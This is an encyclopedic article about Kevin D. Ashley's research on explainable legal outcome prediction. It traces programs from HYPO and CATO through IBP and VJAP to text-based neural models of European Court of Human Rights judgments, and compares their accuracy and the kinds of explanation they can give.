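# Kevin D. Ashley on explainable AI and the limits of legal outcome prediction

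## Ashley's work and the changing roles of case prediction

Case prediction, also called outcome prediction, is the use of a computer to forecast which side will win a legal case or what a court will find. Researchers have worked on it for more than half a century. Some programs use facts that a lawyer has coded by hand, others use the name of the judge, and more recent ones often use only the text of the case. Kevin D. Ashley, a professor of law and intelligent systems at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for decades that such a program should explain its forecast with legal arguments that lawyers can assess. He accepts machine learning, and much of his later work depends on it.

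Ashley came to computing from legal practice. His *Curriculum Vita* (2023) lists a philosophy degree from Princeton in 1973, a Harvard law degree in 1976 and nearly five years at the New York law firm White & Case, where he worked mainly on commercial litigation. He began graduate study in computer science at the University of Massachusetts in 1982 and finished his doctorate in 1988. He rewrote his dissertation as his first monograph, *Modeling Legal Argument* (1990), and published a second, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Analytics*, in 2017. The University of Pittsburgh School of Law's profile, *Kevin D. Ashley*, lists him as a co-editor-in-chief of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*.

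### Precedent and factors

Courts in the United States are expected to decide like cases alike, so an earlier decision, or precedent, gives a reason to decide a similar case the same way. But it can be hard to judge which cases are similar. In *HYPO's Legacy*, Trevor Bench-Capon recalls a famous line of cases in which a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water all counted as relevantly like an automobile, because each was dangerous without looking dangerous. A program that compared these objects by their everyday features would never have grouped them together.

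In case-based reasoning, a computer program tries to solve a new problem by comparing it with decided cases and arguing from the similarities and differences. In *Case-Based Reasoning and Law*, Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2005) count research on artificial intelligence and law among the main fields from which the method developed.

Ashley's test domain was American trade secret law, which protects information that has value and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. A plaintiff must show that the defendant misappropriated the information, either by using it while knowing it was confidential or by obtaining it through dubious means such as deception or bribery. Defendants typically answer that they could have obtained the information from a legitimate source or that they developed it themselves.

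Researchers use the term "factors" for recurring patterns of fact that predictably favor one side in these disputes. A plaintiff's claim is stronger if the plaintiff took security measures or got the defendant to sign a nondisclosure agreement. It is weaker if the plaintiff gave the information away during negotiations, or if a competitor could have worked it out by taking the product apart. Most disputes contain factors on both sides, and no statute sets how much each one weighs. A precedent helps because it shows how a court decided a case with a particular combination of factors.

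### HYPO, CATO and the three-step argument

HYPO, the computer program Ashley developed for his doctorate with his supervisor, Edwina Rissland, put this into practice. They introduced it at the first International Conference on AI and Law, in Boston in 1987. *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers* (Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2012) treats that conference as the birth of the research community.

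HYPO represented facts as dimensions, not yet as factors in the simple sense. A dimension is a scale with one end favoring the plaintiff and the other the defendant. For example, the more outsiders to whom secrets have been disclosed, the worse for the plaintiff. HYPO had thirteen dimensions, and not all of them were true scales. If the defendant paid a bribe, that helps the plaintiff, but if there was no bribe, the dimension does not apply and the defendant gains nothing.

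CATO, which Ashley built in the 1990s with his student Vincent Aleven, replaced the scales with factors that are either present or absent. This loses information, since CATO treats a secret known to six outsiders the same as one known to six thousand. But CATO also arranged its factors in a hierarchy, which it used to argue about whether a difference between two cases matters. Most later work followed CATO, although Bench-Capon describes a revival of dimensions among researchers who want to recover the lost detail.

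HYPO's other contribution was a fixed form of argument in three steps. Bench-Capon illustrates it with *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.*, a 1979 Massachusetts case about the manufacture of blind rivets. The main issue was whether USM's security measures were adequate. Before the argument starts, HYPO ranks the precedents by how "on point" they are. One precedent is more on point than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other shares, and at least one more. HYPO compares these sets of dimensions and does not add up scores. *Space Aero v. Darling* shares three dimensions with *USM* and *Automated Systems* shares two, but neither outranks the other, because at least one of the dimensions *Automated Systems* shares is not among the three that *Space Aero* shares.

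The argument for USM, the plaintiff, then runs as follows.

1. **Cite a case.** The plaintiff won in *Space Aero*, and no case that went the other way is more on point. The program cites it and urges the same result.
2. **Respond.** The program now takes Marson's side and distinguishes the precedent: USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not. It adds two counterexamples, *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*, which are as on point as *Space Aero* and which the defendants won.
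3. **Rebut.** Back on USM's side, the program can distinguish the counterexamples in the same manner and stress any dimension on which USM is stronger. It can also try to show that the disclosures are not fatal, by finding a plaintiff who was at least as badly placed on that dimension and still won.

HYPO could also change the facts to show what would strengthen or weaken either side's position. The program is named after these hypotheticals.

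Bench-Capon gives two reasons why HYPO did not fit a boundary between wins and losses, as a statistician might with cases plotted along thirteen dimensions. First, HYPO had only 33 cases, many of them using no more than four or five of the dimensions, and fitting a boundary would have taken hundreds or thousands. Second, lawyers do not reason that way, and the aim was to model how they do. Since the 1980s, large collections of court opinions have removed the shortage of cases for many areas of law. Ashley's position rests on the second reason, which does not depend on the size of the database.

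In a commentary on the journal's second decade, Sartor, Schilder and Wyner note that the early programs HYPO and CATO took no account of a precedent's date or jurisdiction, so an old ruling from another state could count as much as a recent local one. They also point out that the programs produced arguments for and against. A client deciding whether to sue also needs to know which of those arguments will win.

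### Five roles for prediction

Ashley took up the history of that question in 2019, in *A Brief History of the Changing Roles of Case Prediction in AI and Law*, published in the journal *Law in Context*. In *Law in Context for the Digital Age*, the journal's editors, Casanovas, Chen and Wishart (2019), introduced the article as an account of how machine learning developed in the field and how methods that learn from data complement those that start from expert knowledge. In the abstract, Ashley describes prediction as having grown from "a mere research possibility" into a basic tool, and he names five roles it has played. He doesn't match the roles to programs there, but programs from the field's history fit each one reasonably well.

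The roles also differ in how much explanation they require. In *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, Branting (2020) argues more generally that different legal tasks need different forms of explanation, and that there is no single standard for a good explanation.

**Prediction can help scholars find borderline cases worth writing about.** In 1974 Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard applied a "nearest neighbor" rule to Canadian tax decisions, which predicts that a case will have the same outcome as the decided cases it most resembles. If those similar cases had conflicting outcomes, or if the court departed from them, the case may merit a law professor's comment. The program needs to explain almost nothing for this purpose, because the professor reads the opinion and supplies the reasons.

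Statistical work of this sort goes back to Lee Loevinger, who in 1949 urged the scientific study of legal problems, which he called "jurimetrics". Anne Gardner, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, excluded such programs from the field in 1987 because they drew on data "in which legal rules have no role". *SHYSTER and the authorization of copyright infringement* (1992), a report on a later legal program, objects that Gardner never explains why this should disqualify them. The objection is fair if the only question is whether the programs count as artificial intelligence. But Gardner's observation also matters for explanation, because a program with no legal rules in its data cannot give a legal rule as a reason.

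Case prediction can test whether a model of legal reasoning is reasonable. CATO, the Case Argument Tutorial Program, was built for teaching, but its model can be tested this way. The researcher hides the outcome of a decided case, uses the model to generate arguments for both sides from the remaining cases, and checks whether the side with the better arguments won. If that happens much more often than chance would allow, the factors probably capture something courts respond to. The explanation comes first, and the forecast tests it. The test is not severe, because a model can reach the right result through an argument no court would accept. Ashley claims only that prediction provides "some evidence" of reasonableness.

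When prediction is **the purpose of the model**, the researcher builds a model of legal argument in order to predict outcomes. Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), by Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley, is an example, and a later program called VJAP continued this approach. This role is the most demanding because the argument displayed must be the one that produced the prediction, not a plausible one written afterwards to fit it.

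**Accounting for predictive features outside the model.** Some features that help predict a decision have nothing to do with legal argument. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman forecast US Supreme Court decisions with a random forest, a method that pools the votes of many decision trees, using information such as which justice was voting and which court the case had come from. In the chapter *Models for Predicting Legal Outcomes* of his 2017 book, Ashley sorts predictive features by how much they reveal about the merits, meaning the strength of the legal claim. By his account, the names of judges and law firms and the type of case reveal nothing about the merits, while legal factors reveal a good deal.

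A program that uses such features can still produce an accurate explanation of its prediction, for example that the judge usually rules for defendants. This would be useful to a client deciding whether to settle, but no advocate could put it in a brief. Ashley concedes, however, that software can easily extract names from a court opinion, while finding the factors is considerably harder. His book therefore concentrates on features that capture something of the merits and that a program can feasibly extract.

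**Predicting straight from the text.** In the last role, a machine-learning model uses no features and learns patterns directly from the texts and outcomes of past cases, as in a well-known experiment with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, a review by Villata, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, including Ashley, describes a major shift in the field from feature sets to learning from natural language. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) characterizes the newer methods as largely non-explainable, since they reach legal conclusions without explicit legal reasoning. The model is not given factors or issues, so anyone who wants a legal explanation has to construct one afterwards from whatever can be learned about how the model uses the words. Lawyers still need reasons, perhaps more than before, because the prediction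 no longer comes with an expert's analysis of the facts.

### Forecasting a result and giving reasons for it

A forecast is a claim about what a court will do, and anyone can score a series of forecasts by counting how many were correct. A legal reason is a claim about why the law supports one result over another, and it has to withstand an opponent's reply. For example, "USM has a 30 percent chance" is a forecast, while "USM should win because *Space Aero* did, and the disclosures to outsiders do not change that" is a reason. A sound argument can still lose, and a forecast can be well founded because of who the judge is, even if the legal argument for that result is bad.

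Whether a prediction is enough or arguments are also needed depends on the user. An insurer with a thousand similar claims can benefit greatly from percentages, but a lawyer drafting a brief needs arguments to put in it. A prediction falls even further short of what a judge needs, because a judge must decide the case and justify the decision, and predicting a decision does not justify it. A program that is right about 80 percent of the time may be valuable to a litigant, but a court could hardly accept getting one case in five wrong. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, examine the proposal that judges should consult such programs to make their rulings more consistent. They argue that we must know what information a judge gets from such a program before we can assess the proposal.

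Ashley makes much the same technical distinction. Machine learning uses the frequency of features to learn which ones go with which outcomes. Case-based methods compare cases and predict from the strengths of the competing arguments, so the prediction comes with material for an explanation. HYPO could supply the competing arguments in 1987, but to predict an outcome, a program also needs a rule for deciding which side has the stronger arguments.

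## How a program can predict by making legal arguments

Brüninghaus and Ashley published such a rule in 2003 as part of their Issue-Based Prediction program (IBP). IBP divides the claim into legal issues, decides which side wins each one, and combines the answers into an outcome. Its input is a list of CATO's factors that a person draws up after reading the case.

### How IBP decides a case

IBP relies on a domain model, a map made by experts that links a legal claim to its issues, the factors bearing on each issue, and the cases where those factors occur. The trade secret model follows the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that many courts have adopted. The model divides the claim into five basic issues: value, secrecy, improper means, confidential relationship and use. To win, the plaintiff needs both value and secrecy, plus either improper means or use in breach of a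 confidential relationship. The Restatement gives no firm rule for settling any of these issues, so IBP uses factors and precedents.

*Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (2016), the dissertation of Ashley's doctoral student Matthias Grabmair, reproduces the program's reasoning about *Dynamics Research Corp. v. Analytic Sciences Corp.*, a 1980 Massachusetts case. Three factors favored the plaintiff. It was the only manufacturer of the product, it had taken security measures, and the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement. But the agreement did not specify what was confidential, and the plaintiff had disclosed its information in a public forum.

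IBP found only one factor relevant to the confidential relationship issue, the nondisclosure agreement, so it decided that issue for the plaintiff. The program does not consult precedents when all the factors on an issue favor the same side.

The factors conflicted on the issue of secrecy. The security measures and the agreement favored the plaintiff, while the public disclosure favored the defendant, so IBP retrieved the four past cases that contained all three factors. The defendant had won all four, and IBP therefore decided the issue for the defendant. The plaintiff's unique product also conflicted with the public disclosure on the issue of value. IBP found only one precedent, *National Rejectors*, which the defendant had won.

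The plaintiff needed both value and secrecy to have a trade secret, and it had now lost on both. IBP correctly predicted that the defendant would win.

Past cases do not always agree. If most of them favor one side, IBP hypothesizes that this side wins the issue and then tries to explain away the exceptions. It looks in each exception for a "knockout factor", one so strong that it could account for the result by itself. Suppose that plaintiffs usually won with a certain combination of factors, but lost once. If the losing plaintiff had taken no security measures, that may be why it lost, and the case is weak evidence on the issue in question. If IBP cannot explain every exception, it abstains. If it finds no matching cases, it broadens the search, or abstains if that is impossible.

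Knockout factors need a definition, because otherwise the experts could pick whichever ones made the predictions correct. Under the definition Brüninghaus and Ashley used, which Bench-Capon quotes, a knockout factor must represent conduct that trade secret law typically forbids or encourages, and the side it favors must win at least 80 percent more often than usual when the factor is present. For example, if defendants won 40 percent of all cases, they would have to win at least 72 percent of those with a factor favoring them. IBP does not treat an issue as raised if only weak factors bear on it.

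A lawyer can check this kind of explanation and see where to attack it. In *Dynamics*, the vague wording of the agreement had no effect on IBP's analysis of the confidential relationship, because its domain model did not attach that factor to any issue. The defendant's lawyer would surely have raised the vague wording. The plaintiff's lawyer could object to the use of *National Rejectors*, because the plaintiff in that case had taken no security measures and might have lost for that reason, however valuable its information was. IBP looks for such alternative explanations only when a precedent contradicts its hypothesis, not when one supports it.

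### How well IBP predicted

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP by predicting the outcome of each case from all the others. Published counts of the cases vary from 184 to 186. In the results that Bench-Capon tabulates, IBP got 170 cases right and 15 wrong and abstained once, an accuracy of 91 percent. The next best program, which learned rules from the cases, reached 88 percent. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that treats each factor as a separate piece of evidence, reached 87 percent. The domain model without the precedents was 73 percent accurate.

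CATO scored 78 percent and HYPO 68 percent, but neither was designed to predict, and their abstentions counted against them. HYPO abstained on 50 cases and was right in 93 percent of the rest. IBP therefore outscored HYPO by answering nearly every case, not by giving more reliable answers.

The 91 percent result has proved hard to reproduce. Grabmair rebuilt IBP from the published descriptions and got 85 percent on the full collection, but he could not establish exactly which factors the original had assigned to which issues. With his own domain model, which differs from IBP's in only a few places, he got 79 percent. He also ran the program on the 121 cases that had at least one factor for each side. It scored 81 percent there, but only 59 percent when it had to abstain instead of explaining exceptions away. Always predicting a win for the plaintiff would have scored 61 percent. Much of IBP's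 success therefore came from the experts' judgment about which factors were especially strong.

### Adding the purposes of the law

IBP's output can show that defendants won four similar cases, but not why a public disclosure should outweigh security measures. Grabmair's program, VJAP (Value Judgment-based Argumentative Prediction), is meant to provide this reason by modeling values, which are the purposes that a legal rule serves and that a decision can protect or harm. VJAP uses four values for trade secret law: the plaintiff's interests in its property and in confidentiality, and the public's interests in fair competition and in being able to use public information.

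Each factor affects one or more of these values. It can make an interest more or less legitimate, protect or waive it, or show that someone did or did not interfere with it. For example, a unique product makes the plaintiff's property interest more legitimate, while disclosing the information in negotiations waives that interest. A defendant who obtained the information by deception interfered with fair competition.

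Experts decide which effects exist, but VJAP learns from past cases how much each one weighs. To see how the weights work, consider secrecy in *Dynamics* again. The security measures and the agreement each protect both of the plaintiff's interests, which makes four effects in the plaintiff's favor. The public disclosure waives both interests and strengthens the public's claim to use the information, which makes three effects for the defendant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the plaintiff's effects has a weight of 0.3 and each of the defendant's a weight of 0.6. The totals are 1.2 and 1.8. VJAP's confidence in the plaintiff's argument is the plaintiff's share of the combined weight:

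1.2 / (1.2 + 1.8) = 0.4

VJAP also allows a strong position on one issue to make up for a weak position on another. In *ILG Industries*, the plaintiff had disclosed its information to outsiders, though under restrictions. VJAP generated the argument that the information was so valuable that the plaintiff should face a lower standard of proof on secrecy. It cited *Allen*, in which the plaintiff had taken no security measures and still won. It then generated the defendant's reply that the information in *Allen* had saved time or expense, unlike the information in *ILG*.

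To predict the outcome of a case, VJAP builds a graph of all the arguments it can make for and against the claim, from the top-level rule down to comparisons with precedents. It then passes confidence values up the graph. If a rule has several requirements, the argument is only as strong as the weakest of them. When the two sides cite competing precedents, only the best argument on each side counts, so many poor analogies cannot outweigh one good one. VJAP predicts a win for the plaintiff if confidence in the claim is above 0.5.

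The program learns its 55 weights by trial and error. It starts with random weights, predicts the training cases and counts how many it got right. Then it changes a weight at random and predicts the cases again. It keeps the change if the predictions are at least as good, and sometimes keeps a change that makes them worse, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution.

Grabmair tested VJAP on the same 121 cases. Plaintiffs had won 74 of them. He left out cases with factors for only one side because they are easy to predict and contain nothing to balance. The table shows each program's accuracy at predicting one case from the other 120.

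| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the plaintiff | 61% |
| VJAP, balancing only within a single issue | 69% |
| VJAP without precedents | 71% |
| Decision tree | 78% |
| VJAP with all its arguments | 79% |
| Weighted sum of effects, with no rules or precedents | 80% |
| IBP as rebuilt by Grabmair | 81% |
| VJAP, citing only earlier cases | 84% |
| Naive Bayes | 84% |

The best version of VJAP could cite only cases decided at least a year before the one it was predicting, as a lawyer would have to. It tied with naive Bayes. In a second test, which divided the cases into five groups, naive Bayes did better, by 85 percent to 82. Grabmair (2017), in *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*, calls VJAP's performance competitive with common machine learning models. The collection was too small to test statistical significance meaningfully, and it included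 nine cases he had used while developing the program.

The weighted sum adds up the effects on each side and picks the heavier total, without using any legal rules or precedents. It did about as well as VJAP with all its arguments, and even the best version of VJAP beat it by only about five cases. This is weak evidence that legal argument makes predictions more accurate. VJAP does show that a program can predict through legal arguments without losing much accuracy. That is enough for Ashley's purposes, because the weighted sum gives a lawyer no precedents.

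However, some of the weights behind VJAP's explanations were unstable. The program learned a new set of weights for each of the 121 predictions, and the weight for how far a noncompetition agreement protects confidentiality was spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. A lawyer could still follow an argument that relied on this effect, but should not treat the weight as evidence of how much courts care about it. Other weights were more stable. For example, the program consistently gave a high weight to a plaintiff's waiver of its property interest by not taking security measures.

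Grabmair also did not test whether VJAP's arguments resembled the courts' arguments. He presumed they would not match the opinions very well, because a list of factors leaves out so much of a case.

### A dog bite in Illinois

In 2022 Phelps and Ashley sketched how the same method might apply to another area of law. Their example is hypothetical, and nobody built a program for it.

A woman called JC has looked after a friend's dog before. The friend leaves the dog in her backyard without asking. JC reluctantly lets it stay and gives it a bowl of water and a treat. She is having a party, and when a guest drops a plate of chicken, the dog goes for the chicken and bites the guest badly. Illinois law makes a dog's "owner" liable for an unprovoked attack and defines owners to include people who keep or harbor a dog. The legal question is whether JC kept or harbored this one.

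The precedents support opposite outcomes. In *Steinberg v. Petta*, the court held that an absentee landlord did not become an owner merely by letting his tenants have a dog. In *Docherty v. Sadler*, the court held that a man minding a dog while its owner was on vacation was himself an owner. He had express responsibility for feeding it, giving it water and letting it out.

A domain model would connect the question of whether JC kept or harbored the dog to factors such as how much she cared for it. The guest's case is stronger if JC exercised some care or control over the dog, and weaker if she merely permitted it to be there or gave it minimal care. Factors on both sides apply, so the program would classify the issue as debatable and turn to the precedents. JC's side cites *Steinberg*. The guest replies that JC, unlike the landlord in that case, gave the dog food and water, and cites *Docherty*.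 JC answers that the man in *Docherty* had agreed to take care of the dog, while she only gave it some water and a treat.

A program like VJAP could then bring in the purposes of the law. Phelps and Ashley suggest two: preventing injuries by encouraging people to control animals, and not penalizing people for treating animals humanely. Holding JC liable would serve the first purpose but undermine the second, and they read *Steinberg* as deciding against that kind of tradeoff. They think a court would probably find that JC was not an owner.

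The sketch shows the form of the argument well, but it could not produce a prediction as VJAP does without a collection of dog-bite cases from which to learn the weights. It also fills in only part of the map, leaving out the statute's definition of an owner as anyone who knowingly permits a dog to remain on premises they occupy. JC let the dog stay once she found it. The guest needs only one of the definitions to apply, so JC could win the argument over keeping and harboring and still lose the case.

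### The cost of the models, and what they leave out

For each new area of law, these programs need experts to identify the issues, choose the factors, connect the two, and read and code a collection of cases. VJAP also needs a list of values and effects. In *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, Brüninghaus and Ashley acknowledge that the work of representing cases by hand has slowed the development of such systems. In response, they developed SMILE to find the factors in the text of an opinion and pass them to IBP, but Bench-Capon reports that SMILE performed less well than IBP did.

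Another response is to make the experts' work more systematic. Researchers used ANGELIC, a method for building models of areas of case law, to build a trade secret model that decided 29 of 32 cases correctly. Refined versions got 31 right. These scores are impressive, but the test was very small because most of the case analyses behind IBP were never made available to the researchers.

No collection of cases is likely to cover every combination of factors. Thirteen factors for each side allow about 67 million different pairings of a plaintiff's factors with a defendant's, and IBP had fewer than 200 cases. Dividing a case into issues helps a great deal, because a precedent then has to match on only a few factors at a time. But VJAP was ten percentage points less accurate when it could balance factors only within a single issue, and Grabmair concludes that courts do not decide each requirement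 of a legal rule separately.

It is also unclear how far the trade secret results carry over to other areas. The paper on JusticeBot, a tool that gives landlords and tenants legal information, reports difficulty predicting new landlord-tenant cases from factors that people had annotated. The trade secret cases may have been unusually well suited to prediction. Researchers chose them to cover the issues and factors well, not as a random sample of disputes. They also took the factors from written opinions, which a lawyer with a new client doesn't have, and a judge who has already decided for the defendant may dwell on the facts that support that result.

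Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon raise a more basic objection, that explanations of this kind leave out why a factor applies. In *Dynamics*, IBP starts from the premise that the plaintiff took security measures. But in many trade secret disputes, including the *USM* case that HYPO analyzed, the parties disagree about whether the measures were good enough. The person who coded the case settles that question before the program runs, and the explanation does not show how.

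The dog-bite example has the same problem. JC's bowl of water and treat are the evidence both that she exercised "some measure of care", which helps the guest, and that her care was "minimal", which helps JC. The lawyers would spend much of their time arguing over which description fits, but the program would receive both factors as given.

One reply is that the importance of this objection depends on the task. CATO taught students to compare cases, and Bench-Capon accepts that how an analyst assigns the factors is not important for that. The reply is much less convincing for a program meant to explain a prediction to a client or a court. HYPO's dimensions avoided part of the difficulty, since the two sides could argue from precedents about where a dimension starts to hurt the plaintiff. With simple factors, the analyst decides that in advance.

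A more direct reply is to model the missing step. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) treats a legal decision as a series of stages, from evidence to facts, facts to factors, factors to issues, and issues to an outcome. It proposes standard forms of argument for each stage. A program built this way could give reasons for describing JC's care as minimal, and her opponent could contest them. But experts would have to write down even more for each new area of law.

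## Why Ashley says statistical prediction does not explain

Text-based prediction avoids most of this expert work, because the model learns directly from the wording of past cases.

### Human rights judgments

Much of this research uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgments are publicly available and have separate sections for the procedure, the facts, the court's legal reasoning and the outcome. Researchers typically remove the reasoning and the outcome, then train a model to predict from the remaining text whether the court found a violation.

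In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues used a support vector machine to classify cases as "violation" or "no violation". The method turns each text into a list of numbers, such as how often certain phrases occur, and learns a weight for each number. To classify a new case, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The prediction depends on which side of a threshold the total falls. The program classified about 79 percent of the cases correctly, and the result attracted a lot of press attention.

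To explain the predictions, the researchers listed the groups of words that counted most toward each outcome. One group that predicted a violation of the right to a fair trial included "court", "applicant", "January", "February" and "September". Bench-Capon doubts that a lawyer could persuade the court by pointing to these words.

In 2019 Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues used neural networks, which pass a text through layers of weighted connections. They developed the models on about 8,500 cases and tested them on 3,000. The models also predicted which articles of the Convention the state had violated. But many of the cases were mislabeled. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) found that only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases marked as non-violations really were. In most of the others, the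 court had rejected the application as inadmissible and never ruled on the merits. A model could therefore have scored well partly by recognizing inadmissible applications.

Namazov and colleagues built a corrected collection with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. A neural network of a similar design scored 0.77 out of 1 on this collection, using a measure that both missed violations and false alarms lower.

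Newer language models have not clearly done better. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent cases about freedom of expression. It predicted 77 percent of the outcomes correctly under two sets of instructions and 82 percent under another. Always predicting a violation would have scored 77 percent, so the best result was better by only one case. The sample is far too small to show how well the best models can predict, but the comparison shows why a figure like 79 percent means little unless we know how often the court finds a violation.

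### Judges, parties and law firms

Other tools predict from who is involved in a case. Masha Medvedeva and colleagues predicted human rights decisions from the judges' names alone and were right 60 to 70 percent of the time. *Does Lawyering Matter?*, a study of briefs from 444 employment cases in US federal courts, tried to predict rulings from features such as sentence length, the number of citations and the use of words like "obviously" and "clearly".

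In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 102,721 American civil cases and predicted whether each would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. They used the text of court filings and the past records of judges and law firms, limited to what was on file at the time. Their predictions were right 61 percent of the time, while always predicting a loss would have been right 44 percent of the time. When the program gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time. Intellectual property disputes, the category closest to Ashley's trade secret cases, were among the hardest to predict.

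The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the most useful information. For each filing, the program finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 resolved cases with the most similar texts and records how often the plaintiffs won. It measures similarity as the distance between long lists of numbers that summarize the texts. The method looks a lot like case-based reasoning, and a lawyer could read the cases it finds, but could not tell from the distance whether two cases are close because they raise the same legal issue or because they tell similar stories.

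### Answers without reasons

Ashley (2019), in *Automatically Extracting Meaning from Legal Texts*, describes three limits of programs that analyze legal texts. The programs cannot read as lawyers do and can extract only some of the meaning. Machine learning may produce an answer to a legal question, but it cannot explain the answer or reason robustly about how different circumstances would change it. People must also label more documents by hand to train the programs for new tasks.

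Lawyers constantly ask what would happen if a fact were different, which is why HYPO generated hypotheticals. If someone removes the public disclosure from the *Dynamics* case, the secrecy issue no longer involves a conflict, and IBP decides it for the plaintiff. A text-based model can also process an edited description and return a new number, but the number might change because of the new wording, or hardly change even though the edit matters a great deal in law. Bex and Prakken warn that such programs can miss small differences in language that matter greatly in law, and can treat cases as different because of details that a judge would ignore.

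Phelps and Ashley added a more technical reason in 2022. A neural network stores what it has learned as weights spread across the whole network, and these do not correspond directly to legal knowledge. A user cannot look up the weight for "took security measures", as is possible in VJAP, because the network has no such factor. Accuracy also does not show that the network has learned the law in some hidden form. In 1993 Bench-Capon extracted rules from a very accurate neural network and found that they were not the correct rules for its domain. Other researchers later found the same with newer methods.

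Phelps and Ashley accept that a neural network could predict the outcomes of disputes accurately without a structured map of legal concepts, but they deny that it could explain its predictions in terms that lawyers are likely to understand. Their claim is narrower than that of *Natural Language Processing in Legal Tech*, a book chapter, which argues that programs need such a map to assess likely outcomes successfully.

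Ashley also objected to how companies sold legal technology. In a 2019 interview, HEC's *World Authority Underlines Potential of AI Data Mining for Law*, he agreed that the field was "cluttered and confused" and blamed "extraordinary claims from the commercial side". He had seen AI fail to meet earlier waves of expectations. But he thought automated contract analysis had already shown great promise, and in his article from the same year he called the three limits temporary "to some extent".

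### Highlighting the influential text

Some neural networks assign attention scores to parts of a text, and software can highlight the parts with the highest scores. If those parts influenced the prediction most, perhaps a reader could use them to work out the reasons for it.

Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues tested this idea in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (2021). Their network combined words into representations of sentences, then combined those into a representation of the whole document, with attention scores highlighting the parts that counted most. The network could predict decisions, but when 61 people tried to solve a legal problem, the highlighting did not demonstrably make them faster or more accurate. In a commentary on the study, Ashley stressed that participants had trouble seeing how the highlighted text related to the issue they were deciding.

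Later methods choose the passages differently but have the same problem. Namazov and colleagues used two programs to extract the passages that most affected a model's predictions in ten human rights cases. A legal expert then read each set of extracts without the rest of the case, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there was one. The expert answered no to both questions for nine of the ten sets from one program and seven of the ten from the other. Many extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based". Passages that another expert had picked by hand from the same cases, mostly whole paragraphs, were far more adequate.

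The study was small, with ten cases and one person judging quality. But one of the programs had done much better than random selection on statistical tests of whether its extracts drove the predictions. So an extract can be a fairly accurate record of what influenced a model and still be useless as a legal reason.

Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, looked at past cases instead of words, because lawyers argue from precedents. They wanted to know which training cases had influenced each prediction. Deleting each case in turn and retraining the model would have taken far too long with more than 8,000 cases, so they used a mathematical shortcut to estimate the effect of giving one case slightly more weight. They then compared the influential cases with the precedents that the judges had relied on.

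The models matched the judges poorly. The highest correlation was 0.18, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Models that predicted better did not necessarily match the judges better. The comparison is imperfect because judges cite only some of the relevant precedents, but it gives little reason to hope that more accurate models will use precedent as judges do.

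### Labels that a lawyer can use

Branting and colleagues then applied a different method, called SCALE, to disputes over internet domain names before the World Intellectual Property Organization. The complainant must show that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

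Annotators labeled sentences in the findings sections of a sample of decisions. One label marked findings that the domain name contained the entire trademark, and another marked findings that the holder sought to profit from confusion with the trademark. Software then copied the labels to sentences with similar meanings in other decisions. This gave the researchers enough labeled text to train a model to predict the labels from the facts and the parties' contentions. A second model predicted the outcome from the labels.

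The researchers had good reason not to predict new cases from findings. A new case has no findings yet, and the result is almost explicit in them, so a simple program that read them could predict the outcome almost perfectly.

SCALE's labels work much like factors. As Branting explains, a complainant could learn from such a system that a claim is weak because it lacks an assertion that the domain name contains the trademark or resembles it in some other recognized way. The complainant can act on this explanation. The method also reduces the annotation work that Ashley identified as a limit, because annotators label only a sample of decisions and need language skills more than expertise in the area of law.

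In the commentary, Ashley called SCALE a major improvement over highlighting. He suggested that if programs could find factors in case texts, models of legal argument could use them to explain and test predictions. But he questioned whether the method would work beyond domain-name decisions, which use unusually consistent language and, he suspected, mostly repeat a few issues and factual situations. The method also needs decisions that set out their findings, which not every tribunal provides.

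SCALE still leaves part of the prediction unexplained. The model that assigns the labels is itself text-based, so a lawyer can see a bad faith label but may not be able to see why the model assigned it. IBP has a similar gap, but a person assigns its factors and can at least answer questions about them. The experiment with 61 people tested highlighting, so it provides no direct evidence that SCALE's labels would help them more.

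### When a probability is enough

Suppose a plaintiff could win $1 million at trial, but going to trial would cost $100,000, and the defendant offers $250,000 to settle. With a 30 percent chance of winning, a trial is worth $200,000 on average after costs, so the plaintiff should probably accept. With a 40 percent chance, it is worth $300,000, and the plaintiff should probably refuse. The plaintiff needs an accurate probability to make this calculation, but not a legal argument. Daniel Katz, who worked on the Supreme Court forecasts, calls this kind of forecasting "quantitative legal prediction".

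The alternative is often a lawyer's estimate, which may not be very good. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that litigants and their lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases. A reliable number from a program, even without an explanation, may well be more useful for this purpose than a well-argued guess.

A client who learns that the chance of winning is 30 percent will often want to know why it is so low and how to raise it. Branting treats these as the natural questions for someone assessing a claim. The number does not help the client decide whether to look for a missing witness or drop part of the claim.

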